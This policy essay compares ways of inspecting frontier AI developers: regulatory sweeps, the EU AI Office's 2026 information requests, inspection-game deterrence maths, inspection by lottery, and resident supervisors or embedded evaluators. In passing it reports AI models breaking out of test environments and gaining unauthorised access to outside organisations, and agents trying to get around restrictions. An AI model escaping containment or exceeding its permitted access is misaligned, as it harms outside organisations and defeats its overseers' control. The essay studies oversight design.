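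By OSHA's own count, it carried out nearly 7,000 heat inspections in roughly the first two and a half years, which led to about 60 citations and almost 1,400 letters warning employers of a hazard. Citations were few partly because there is no specific federal standard on heat, so OSHA has to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe. The figures also show that a sweep can take many visits for each violation it establishes. Supporters would count the letters as a success, since the aim was to get water, shade and rest to workers before anybody collapsed.

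In a multi-firm review, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collects data or documents from a sample of firms that offer the same service, sometimes interviews staff or visits, and publishes examples of good and poor practice, usually without naming the firms. In one case, it asked 22 of the largest financial advice firms whether clients who pay every year for ongoing advice were getting the yearly financial review that the fee is meant to cover. Firms had delivered the financial review in 83 percent of cases, according to results published in February 2025. In another 15 percent the client had declined or had not replied, and in fewer than 2 percent the firm had made no attempt to deliver it.

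The result was useful because it was reassuring. If the FCA had investigated only the firm with the most complaints, it might have found missing reviews there and assumed the practice was common. However, the data came from the firms themselves, and a firm that charged for reviews it never gave would have had a reason to say the client had not responded.

### The AI Office's first requests

The closest thing to a sweep in AI so far is the AI Office's first set of formal requests for information, which it sent on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The Office used its power under Article 91 to demand documents. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), thought the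 request was less simple than the title suggested.

The Office expected providers to have worked out whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk, written the required documentation, and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that sets out one way to comply with the Act, or to have met the requirements of the Code's three chapters some other way. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their heavier duties.

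Virkkunen described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers use cybersecurity and physical security to prevent people or AIs from stealing their models. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

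The other set of questions was about copyright. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published very little or nothing. Euractiv reported that the Commission had sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. The Commission wrote to those that had not published the summary or had not answered its earlier informal questions about copyright.

Reports differ on what the number 30 covers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) and *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) both give "more than 30" as the total number of recipients, whom Borak places in the United States, Europe and Asia. The differing reports would be consistent if every recipient got the copyright questions and only some also got the safety questions. The Commission has not published a list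 of names.

Some leading developers were missing from the August round. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. This is a sensible way to save time, and the European Commission's summary of Article 91 confirms that the Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before making a formal request. But the exemption also removed the main advantage of a sweep. If the Office gathered information from the leading developers in meetings and from the others by questionnaire, it could not easily compare the two.

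The missing developers probably included OpenAI and Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted in September that the requests had gone mainly to companies outside the informal exchange with the Office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one, but said it was in close contact with both. The two also had the best-known incidents of the summer. OpenAI's was the break-in at Hugging Face, while Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems.

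Both companies received formal questions in October. Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that they had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found these insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new requests asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission.

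Stanciuc reported that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so the outcome is uncertain. People familiar with the matter argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt it.

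### Partly a sweep and partly a reaction

News reports in August and September, including those by Borak and The Star, presented the requests as a response to the summer's incidents. The timing fits, since the incidents came to light in July. But the Office's powers also began on 2 August, and some first step was likely then anyway.

| Request | Who received it | How the Commission chose them | Prompted by an incident at that firm? |
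|---|---|---|---|
| August, copyright | More than 30 companies | They had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions | No |
| August, safety and security | Some developers of the most advanced models | They were not already in close dialogue with the Office | Probably not for most |
| October, safety and security | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their models had broken into outside systems | Yes |

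The copyright questions are unrelated to the break-ins. The Commission chose the companies because something was missing from their public record, an approach similar to OSHA's list of non-reporters. It left out companies that had already complied. A full sweep would have included them, if only to check whether their summaries were accurate.

The August safety questions are closest to a sweep. Most of the developers that received them had presumably reported no break-in, so for them the questions were unprompted, even if events at OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested the subject. Regulators often choose subjects in response to incidents. The CNIL, for example, chose data security for 2026 after two years of large leaks. But if regulators base a sweep on the latest incident, they will ask every developer about that kind of failure and may not ask any of them about the next one.

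The October requests were a prompted inquiry, and they cast doubt on the reason for the August exemptions. The Office had relied on informal dialogue with the developers it knew best, and within two months it found that the documents two of them had sent were not enough. If it had put the same formal questions to everyone in August, it would have had written answers from OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier, with possible fines for any that were false or misleading.

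A defender of the exemption could point out that dialogue can produce things a questionnaire cannot. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was itself testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers may be more willing to offer that kind of access while relations are friendly. This is a good reason to keep the dialogue going, but the Office could have sent the questionnaire as well.

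### How much a written answer is worth

The most common objection to sweeps is that the answers are shallow. A questionnaire collects what a firm writes about itself, usually after its lawyers have read the draft. The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, which should discourage lying, but the people who write the answers can't report weaknesses they don't know about. If OpenAI had been asked in June whether its test environments were secure, it might have answered yes and believed it.

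Inspectors can solve part of the problem by asking better questions. They can ask for the report of the last attempt to break out of the test environment, including the date and who made the attempt, instead of asking whether the environment is secure. A developer that never made such an attempt will have no report to send, which shows that it doesn't know the answer. Inspectors can then use the responses to the sweep to choose which firms to visit and check.

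The invented jurisdiction shows how useful the answers must be to justify the time spent on them. Suppose that reading and checking one reply takes a twentieth of the time of a full inspection. Forty replies then take the time of two of the ten inspections, leaving eight. If the answers were worthless and inspectors chose the eight firms at random, they would find an average of 0.4 dangerous firms a year (8 × 2/40) instead of 0.5. To break even, inspectors must find a dangerous firm in one of every 16 inspections instead of one in 20.

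Suppose an inspectorate questions 40 firms and can visit eight a year. Six firms give odd answers, and one of those six is dangerous. Visiting all six finds that firm, and two visits chosen at random from the other 34 firms find another 0.06 on average. The total is 1.06 dangerous firms a year, about twice the result of choosing every visit at random, and the inspectorate also learns something about the 32 firms it doesn't visit. This result depends entirely on dangerous firms giving odd answers more often than safe ones. If dangerous firms write the best answers, questioning the whole group leads inspectors away from them.

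Comparing developers reveals the one that differs from the rest, but it can miss a weakness they all share. Borak lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose models were involved in the recent hacking incidents. If an inspector had compared these three in the spring, poor containment might have looked like normal practice. With only six frontier developers, the average is a weak guide to what is safe. Inspectors therefore also need to compare the answers with an outside standard, such as the Code of Practice or the methods that laboratories in other fields use to contain dangerous material.

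### Announced themes and slow follow-up

The CNIL and the European Data Protection Board announce their subjects in advance, so firms can prepare. Some will tidy their paperwork and change nothing else. Others will fix the problem, including firms that no inspector will ever visit, so the regulator gets improvements without having to inspect. Firms are more likely to make real fixes where the duty is concrete. A company that sets up a working procedure for people who ask to see their data has done most of what the law requires, but one that rewrites its description of its test environment may have made nobody safer.

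Announcing a theme also tells firms what the regulator will probably not look at that year. The CNIL deals with this by keeping the other two routes open, so that a complaint about a different subject can still lead to an investigation. This works less well for AI developers, because outsiders see too little of them to complain. An AI inspectorate with yearly themes would need to reserve some inspections for subjects it had not announced.

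Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for data protection, because a developer can replace a model within fifteen weeks of being asked about it. The Office sent its first requests on 24 August. By 6 December, fifteen weeks later, the Commission had still only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, though these two had not received their requests until October. A firm that ignores a request gains more time, because the Commission must send a second one before it can fine the firm for not replying, according to Euractiv.

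Part of this delay comes from the law, which requires the Office to ask for information before it can test a model for compliance. Part comes from the small number of people available to read the answers. Replies from more than 30 companies would be a heavy load for the 36 people Stan counted in the unit, even if colleagues elsewhere in the Office read the copyright answers. Agence Europe reported that ENISA gives the Commission's staff some technical support.

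Supporters of sweeps reply that inspectors can start visiting firms as soon as the first odd answer arrives. Inspectors can also put questions about the fastest-changing matters, such as agents' access to the internet, in a short first letter with an early deadline. If an inspectorate already has evidence against a firm, it can go there at once while the questionnaires are still out.

If inspectors visit only the developers with odd answers, a firm with ordinary answers has no reason to expect a visit, even if those answers are false. OSHA addresses the same problem by inspecting a random sample of workplaces with low injury rates, and an AI inspectorate could likewise visit a random sample of the developers whose answers raised no questions.

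## The case for choosing developers by lot

An inspectorate could choose all its visits by lot, not only the few used to check low scores and ordinary answers. Every firm on the list would then have a known chance of a visit. The inspector would need a complete list and a fair draw, but no indicators or weights.

If inspectors choose developers by lot, firms cannot predict who will be picked, so none can be sure it is safe from audit this year. A lottery also prevents favouritism, because the official who runs it has no say in the result. And short of visiting every firm, a lottery is the only way to measure how common violations are among firms that nobody suspects. Inspectors who follow scores and complaints visit firms that already look bad, and the violations they find there are a poor guide to the rest.

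### Why inspectors and firms both gain from being unpredictable

Game theorists model the first part as an inspection game. One player decides whether to inspect, the other decides whether to break a rule, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the model to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

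*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the simplest version of the game. Applied to AI, the game has a developer that gains G by skipping a safeguard and pays a penalty F if an inspector visits. A visit costs the inspector k, and catching a violation is worth r. F is greater than G, r is greater than k, and for now we assume that a visit always uncovers the violation.

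| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the safeguard | Developer: G − F; inspector: r − k | Developer: G; inspector: 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer: 0; inspector: −k | Developer: 0; inspector: 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always visited, the developer would always comply, and every visit would be wasted. If the inspector then stopped visiting, the developer would start skipping the safeguard, and visits would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. The developer is indifferent when the chance of a visit is G/F, and the inspector is indifferent when the share of developers breaking the rule is k/r. If a visit costs 1 (k) and a catch is worth 20 (r), that share is 5 percent, or 2 firms in 40.

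In this model, the rate at which developers break the rule, k/r, does not depend on the penalty F. If a legislature doubled the fine, inspectors would visit half as often and developers would break the rule as often as before. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this the paradox of the game and try to resolve it by simulating limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy peers who did better. In the simulations, high penalties and penalties barely above the gain from breaking the rule both tend to eliminate violations, while middling penalties work worst. This pattern is too odd to use as a basis for setting fines.

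The inspector can also commit in advance to the odds of a visit. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector who announces these odds and then obeys a "roulette wheel" whose odds outsiders can verify. Because of this commitment, the inspector no longer eases off when firms behave well. If the odds are right, the firm's best response is to comply, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes cheat.

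In von Stengel's model, however, the firm can count visits, so it complies only while the inspector has visits left and breaks the rule in every period after the last one. Suppose an inspector can visit a firm once in four quarters, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from it. By von Stengel's formula, the chance of a visit should be 1 in 5 in the first quarter. If the inspector hasn't yet visited, the chance rises to 1 in 4 in the second quarter, 1 in 3 in the third and certainty in the fourth. At the start of the year, the visit therefore has a 20 percent chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a 40 percent chance of falling in the last. The inspector is more likely to visit in the last quarter because an early visit leaves the firm free to break the rule for the rest of the year.

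An inspectorate can avoid much of this problem by putting each firm back into the draw as soon as its inspection ends. OSHA instead exempts recently inspected workplaces for 36 months. This spreads the burden more evenly, but it also means employers know when they can relax.

Committing to audit odds is useful against hidden violations. Leshem's *Commitment versus Flexibility* examines offenders who break a rule openly and irreversibly, so the authority must respond after the fact. A developer that published the weights of an untested model would be such an offender. A lottery adds little in that case because the violation is already visible.

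### How large the penalty has to be

The game also yields a test of whether a given lottery deters anyone. Let p be the chance that a firm gets an inspection, and d the chance that the inspection finds the fault. A firm that skips a safeguard gains G for certain and loses F with probability p × d. If it cares only about the average result, it complies when

p × d × F ≥ G

or, after dividing both sides by p × d × G, when F/G ≥ 1/(p × d). With ten visits a year among 40 developers, p is 0.25. If an inspection finds a hidden fault 60 percent of the time (an invented figure), p × d is 0.15, and the penalty must be at least 6.7 times the gain.

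Inspectors can also raise an alarm about a firm that obeyed the law. The mathematical study *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes "imperfect" inspection games that include both this error and missed violations. False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a careful firm then also risks the penalty. If inspectors wrongly found a fault at one in ten of the careful firms they inspected, the condition would become p × (d − 0.1) × F ≥ G, and the penalty would have to be 8 times the gain.

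The table applies the same test to the fines in current AI laws. Its last column shows 15 percent of the highest fine, which is the largest gain that the fine would deter at these odds.

| Law | Highest fine | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| EU, provider with turnover of up to €500 million | €15 million | €2.25 million |
| EU, provider with turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €90 million |
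| California | $1 million | $150,000 |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $150,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $450,000 |

The American rows are hypothetical because none of the three states can inspect a developer, so p is zero. Even if they could, a $1 million fine would not deter a large developer from skipping a costly test.

The European fines are much larger, but for a large provider the break-even gain is still only 0.45 percent of yearly turnover, or less than two days' sales. Suppose a provider with €20 billion in turnover could earn an extra €200 million by releasing a model six weeks early, without the tests it had promised. The expected fine is €90 million, so skipping the tests would be profitable. To deter the provider by fines alone, the AI Office would have to raise the chance of a visit from 25 to about 56 percent, or by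 less if it also found faults more reliably. A ban from the EU market would cost such a company far more than €600 million, so the threat of a ban could be enough to deter it if developers believed the Commission would carry it out.

These calculations also assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, which regulators often don't do. The condition also covers only deliberate choices. A developer that wrongly believes its test environment is secure hasn't weighed the risk of a fine, so the threat of one won't correct the mistake, though an inspection might.

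### Ten draws among forty developers

In the invented jurisdiction, two of the 40 developers are dangerous and the inspectorate draws ten. The chance that the draw misses both is (30/40) × (29/39), or 56 percent, so it has a 44 percent chance of including at least one. It includes exactly one in 38 percent of years and both in 6 percent. If an inspection finds the fault only 60 percent of the time, the chance of exposing at least one dangerous firm in a given year is 28 percent.

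Repeating the draw raises a firm's chance of being audited. If the inspectorate holds a fresh draw from the full list each year, a given firm has a 42 percent chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of not being chosen in three years, and so a 58 percent chance of at least one visit.

A four-year rota would do better on coverage. After four yearly draws, a lottery would on average have left about 13 firms without a visit, while others would have had two or three. This uneven coverage is the drawback of being unpredictable. A firm visited this year under the rota could be sure of no visit for the next three years, whereas under the lottery its chance next year is still 25 percent.

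The draw also produces a rough estimate of how many firms are dangerous. Suppose all ten visits find nothing and the inspections are perfect. At 95 percent confidence, that result is still consistent with as many as nine dangerous firms among the 40. If this happened three years in a row, and the same firms were dangerous throughout, the upper limit would fall to three. Inspecting firms picked by a score could not support such an estimate, because those firms are not typical of the rest.

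### Random inspections of Californian workplaces

Lotteries also make it possible to find out whether inspections work. Inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. But injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so comparing a workplace before and after a visit can make the inspection look effective when it wasn't.

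California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, offered a way around this problem by selecting some workplaces in dangerous industries at random between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 others. They matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region and, where they had a choice, picked the one closest in number of employees. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the employers' own logs because inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if the visit caused injuries.

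The inspected firms later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26 percent lower. Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms and 5.6 percent of the others had closed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team found no effect on jobs, payroll or sales either, but the margin of error for sales was almost 9 percentage points in each direction, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

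The evidence is a little weaker than the word "randomized" suggests. The researchers never had the list Cal/OSHA drew from, so they built the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons, a US Department of Labor review classed the study as well conducted but non-experimental and rated its evidence of cause and effect "moderate". The same three researchers later ran a randomised trial of OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

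The Californian result is encouraging for AI in one respect. Cal/OSHA chose these firms by lot within dangerous industries, not because of a complaint or an accident, and its visits still made them safer on average. But the study measured only the effect of receiving a visit. Levine told Congress that it could not measure whether the threat of a visit made other workplaces more careful, and the deterrence condition depends entirely on that threat.

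### Brazil's municipal lotteries

Brazil provides better evidence on the threat. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office (CGU) began auditing how local governments spent federal money. It chose the municipalities by public lottery, held together with the national lottery in Brasília. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) reports 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015.

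After drawing a municipality, the CGU also selects inspection orders at random to decide which projects the auditors will examine, such as the building of a school or the purchase of medicine. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spends one or two weeks checking accounts and visiting sites. The auditors cannot add projects on their own authority. Their report goes online and to prosecutors, courts, the federal police and the local council.

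A municipality's chance of being audited averaged 1.3 percent per lottery. Over a mayor's term, it ranged from 8.6 percent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4 percent in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors couldn't calculate these chances in advance because the number of lotteries a year depended on the federal budget and varied from one to seven.

Because the CGU audited some municipalities more than once, Avis and colleagues could compare those being audited for the first time with those that had been audited before. The lottery made the two groups alike in other respects. Those with an earlier audit had 8 percent less corruption, and an audit raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by 20 percent. Corruption also fell by 7.5 percent for each additional audited neighbour in municipalities with local media, where mayors could hear about the neighbour's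 audit. The audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as badly filled-in forms, presumably because it was not deliberate.

The three economists conclude that the audits worked mainly by making mayors more afraid of prosecution. In their model, legal consequences account for 72 percent of the fall in corruption. This fits the deterrence condition, in which a visit without a penalty deters nobody. It also suggests that a state may deter few AI developers if it gives inspectors the right to enter their laboratories but keeps its fines at $1 million.

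A separate experiment, which Avis and colleagues summarise, tested whether the threat of an audit changes what officials do before any auditor arrives. In May 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen by lottery, a year later. This gave each a 25 percent chance of an audit, the same as in the invented jurisdiction and about 20 percentage points above normal. The economists Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

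Avis and colleagues found less corruption after audits, though von Stengel's model would lead one to expect mayors to relax, because the CGU exempts an audited municipality from the next several lotteries (3 at some times, 12 at others). Corruption may have fallen because auditors examine the previous three or four years of spending, so a later audit can still uncover money that a mayor steals during the exemption.

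### Tax returns that nobody suspected

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits mainly to measure how well taxpayers comply with tax law. It began them in 1964 and usually repeated them every three years until a last study of 1988 returns, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Closing the gap* (2007). By the early 2000s, the agency was working with compliance data from the late 1980s, according to *Tax Administration* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. The IRS resumed random audits with about 45,000 returns for the tax year 2001.

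The draw is simple enough for an outsider to check. For 2017, the IRS sorted returns into 88 groups by income and other features and set a sampling rate for each. The chance of selection ranged from 1 in 58,692 in the largest group to 1 in 138 in a small one. A computer turned a starting value, called the seed, into a list of 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1. Each return got the next number on the list, and the agency selected the return if its number was no higher than its group's rate. The same seed always gives the same list, so anyone who has the seed and the returns can repeat the draw.

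In 2022, a news report suggested that the IRS had not chosen certain taxpayers for audit at random. *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the original samples of more than 10,900 returns for each of 2017 and 2019 were random. A contractor who had not worked on the draws repeated them and got the same returns. But the IRS lacked the staff to audit that many returns, so it made a second draw to cut each sample to 4,000, without first recording the random seed.

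TIGTA found no misconduct, but it could not rule out that someone had picked a seed to keep a particular person in. If the second draw treated all returns alike, each had a 37 percent chance of staying in, so a dishonest official would have needed fewer than three tries on average to find such a seed. The claim that a lottery favours nobody therefore depends on a record the official makes before the draw. For AI developers, an inspectorate could hold the draw in public, as Brazil does.

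In the tax years 2014 to 2016, Americans paid about 85 percent of the tax they owed on time and without enforcement, leaving an average shortfall of $496 billion a year, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The figures for individual income tax come from the random audits, which also show where the problem is concentrated. About 65 percent of people with income from their own unincorporated business reported too little of it, by an average of about $13,500.

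The same programme provides one of the few estimates of d, the chance that an inspection finds the fault. Examiners differ in skill, and the IRS uses those differences to estimate how much the best possible examiner would have found. For individuals who understated their tax, the audits uncovered $145 billion a year, about 52 percent of the adjusted estimate of $278 billion. GAO criticised the agency for not investigating why examiners miss so much, and the adjustment could be too high or too low. If d were 0.52 in the invented jurisdiction, the penalty would have to be 7.7 times the gain. Inspectors of AI models might do worse because they have less experience and work with less familiar material.

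### Most visits find nothing

Critics usually complain that lotteries waste inspectors' time. In the invented jurisdiction, 19 out of 20 visits go to safe firms. A pure lottery also ignores how much harm each firm could do, so ten random visits there prevent less than a third as much harm as a plan that starts with the frontier developers. Defenders of lotteries can't remove that difference, but they can say that the plan depends on guessing correctly where the severe harm lies, and that somebody has to check the guess.

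Choosing by lot also burdens careful firms. *National research program* reports that the earlier American programme ended amid cost overruns and taxpayers' complaints that it was intrusive. To make its successor less intrusive, staff first compared each selected return with information the agency already held, so that they could accept accurate returns without contacting anyone. They could accept only 5.5 percent of returns this way. An AI inspectorate might well be unable to clear most developers from their published documents, which show much less than tax records do.

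Random visits are also easy to cut, because nobody notices the violations they would have found. The American sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2017, partly for lack of staff. Since 2020 the agency has used AI models to help choose the returns. Of the 4,000 for 2021, only 1,500 came from a draw in which every return could be chosen, and the agency picked the other 2,500 for their likely yield.

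In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, such a decline can end with everybody breaking the rules. Inspectors in the model gain only by catching someone, so if they are very scarce and violations start out rare, they lose more than they gain from visits and begin to copy colleagues who stay away. Real inspectors have salaries and legal duties, so this extreme result is unlikely. But an agency that judges its staff by violations found will push them toward making fewer visits, and a legislature that wants a lottery to last would do better to fix the number of random visits in advance.

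### Six frontier developers

The other serious objection is that there are too few AI developers for a lottery to work well. The IRS draws from more than a hundred million returns and Brazil from thousands of municipalities, but an AI inspectorate would draw from perhaps 40 firms, of which six matter most. With so few firms, random audits give a poor estimate of how many are dangerous. After ten clean visits, the number could still be anywhere from zero to nine. But having few firms doesn't weaken deterrence, which depends on the chance of a visit, the chance of detection, the penalty and the gain from breaking the rules.

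Choosing among the six frontier developers by lot makes little sense, though, because ten visits are enough to cover them all. Similarly, the tax agency draws no random sample of big corporations because it already audits so many of them, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business. It estimates their unpaid tax by calculation.

Lots can still decide when the inspectors come and what they look at, as they do in Brazil. Suppose a frontier developer knows it will get one visit a year, but not in which month. If it drops a safeguard for one month and the inspectors see only what is happening when they arrive, p is 1 in 12. At d = 0.6, the penalty would have to be 20 times the gain to deter this. If the law made the developer keep records of its tests and of its internal use of models, and the inspectors read everything since their last visit, p would be 1 and the penalty would need to be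 only 1.7 times the gain.

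## The case for watching every frontier developer all the time

A yearly visit, even on an unpredictable date, leaves a developer unobserved for most of the year. Supporters of continuous supervision would instead give each frontier developer a permanent team of public officials, with standing rights to read documents, question staff and attend meetings. The inspectorate would then only have to decide which firms count as frontier developers.

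Peter Wills makes this argument at length in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Wills describes supervision as a right to information beyond the standard reports, combined with discretion over what to ask for and how to respond. Wills would let supervisors forbid, delay, modify or reverse the release of a model. Without such powers, even supervisors with full access to information would have little influence on a company in a hurry.

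The main benefit of constant monitoring is finding faults sooner. Suppose a developer drops a safeguard on a random day and doesn't restore it. A yearly inspection with a 60 percent chance of finding the fault, the invented figure used earlier, would discover it after 14 months on average. A resident team that checked the safeguard every week would take about nine and a half weeks on average, even if each check had only a 10 percent chance of finding the fault. But this assumes that the checks are independent, and a team with a blind spot would miss the same thing every week.

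### Resident officials in banks and nuclear plants

Regulators watch firms most continuously in banking and nuclear power. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They spent most of their time on reports, which the biggest banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. They also met regularly with the bank's people, from directors to specialists in a single line of business. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2015) gives an example of a question supervisors ask at these meetings: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" No form would include that question, and the answer may reveal that nobody had thought much about the decision.

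Less often, the team examines one subject in depth. Even then, the Federal Reserve mainly judges whether the bank has a sound process for finding and managing its risks. Examiners check the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's summary is misleading.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They have offices on site, walk through the plant, check equipment and watch the operators. Federal rules give them the same access as the plant's employees and forbid staff to announce that an inspector has arrived, so staff should not know which room an inspector will enter next.

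Supervisors can watch a developer continuously without being based on its site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, keeps staff permanently in large banks, while British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Supervisors of AI developers could also work mostly from their own offices, because nearly all the evidence is digital. They would do better to carry out any close study of model weights on the developer's premises, however, because a copy kept elsewhere would give thieves a second place to steal the weights from.

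An AI supervisor could use the same layers. The routine layer might be a daily feed from the developer's own monitoring, showing which unreleased models its staff used and how often its AI agents tried to get around a restriction. Regular meetings would cover decisions such as postponing a safety test. Once or twice a year, the team could examine one subject closely, for example by trying to repeat a test whose result looked surprisingly good.

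Few industries have resident supervisors because accidents must be harmful enough to justify the expense and firms must be few enough to make supervision manageable. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and, as of 2014, had eight banks under the fullest form of Federal Reserve supervision. It has only a handful of frontier developers, so both conditions hold for them if their models can cause disasters on the scale that regulators fear.

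Developers concentrate safety tests around the release of a model, but they may use their most capable models internally long before any customer sees them. A supervisor with standing access could monitor that use, which an inspector who waits for a release would miss. A resident team might also have asked about the test environments before the break-ins of summer 2026, although it could have missed the weakness, as the developers did.

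### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

No government has resident supervisors at an AI developer, but some developers have let in private evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators employee-like access and pointed to bank supervisors as a precedent.

Evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gained access to Anthropic in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the findings METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides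 what falls into those categories.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators compared a private version of the company's August report with extensive internal data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for risks from AI that speeds up AI research. Publishing that disagreement counts in favour of the arrangement, since an evaluator under the company's control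 would probably have kept quiet about it.

The other result shows the limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the categories announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on the points where judgement mattered most.

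A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would have to step aside. The October terms address part of this criticism, because Anthropic gave up any veto over the findings. The objection about authority still stands, because METR cannot fine Anthropic or order it to stop anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

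OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

These arrangements are third-party audits, even though the evaluators work inside the company as bank examiners do. The developer chose the evaluators, no law obliges it to keep them, and no public authority directs their work. Anthropic seems to accept that governments should have a role. By 15 December 2026 it aims to suggest what governments could do to help evaluators of this kind, such as who should pay them, what they should be able to see and how they could stay independent.

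### How much an auditor can vouch for

Even an evaluator inside a company can depend heavily on what the company shows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this dependence visible. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit can support, so a good result at a low level may mean less than a mixed result at a high level.

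Level 1 was the best practice in use when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Auditors at this level rely largely on the company's information and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

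This scale is discouraging for advocates of supervision, because if auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception even with deep access, officials with the same tools probably can't either. Officials do have one advantage, since a company that lies to them may be breaking the law.

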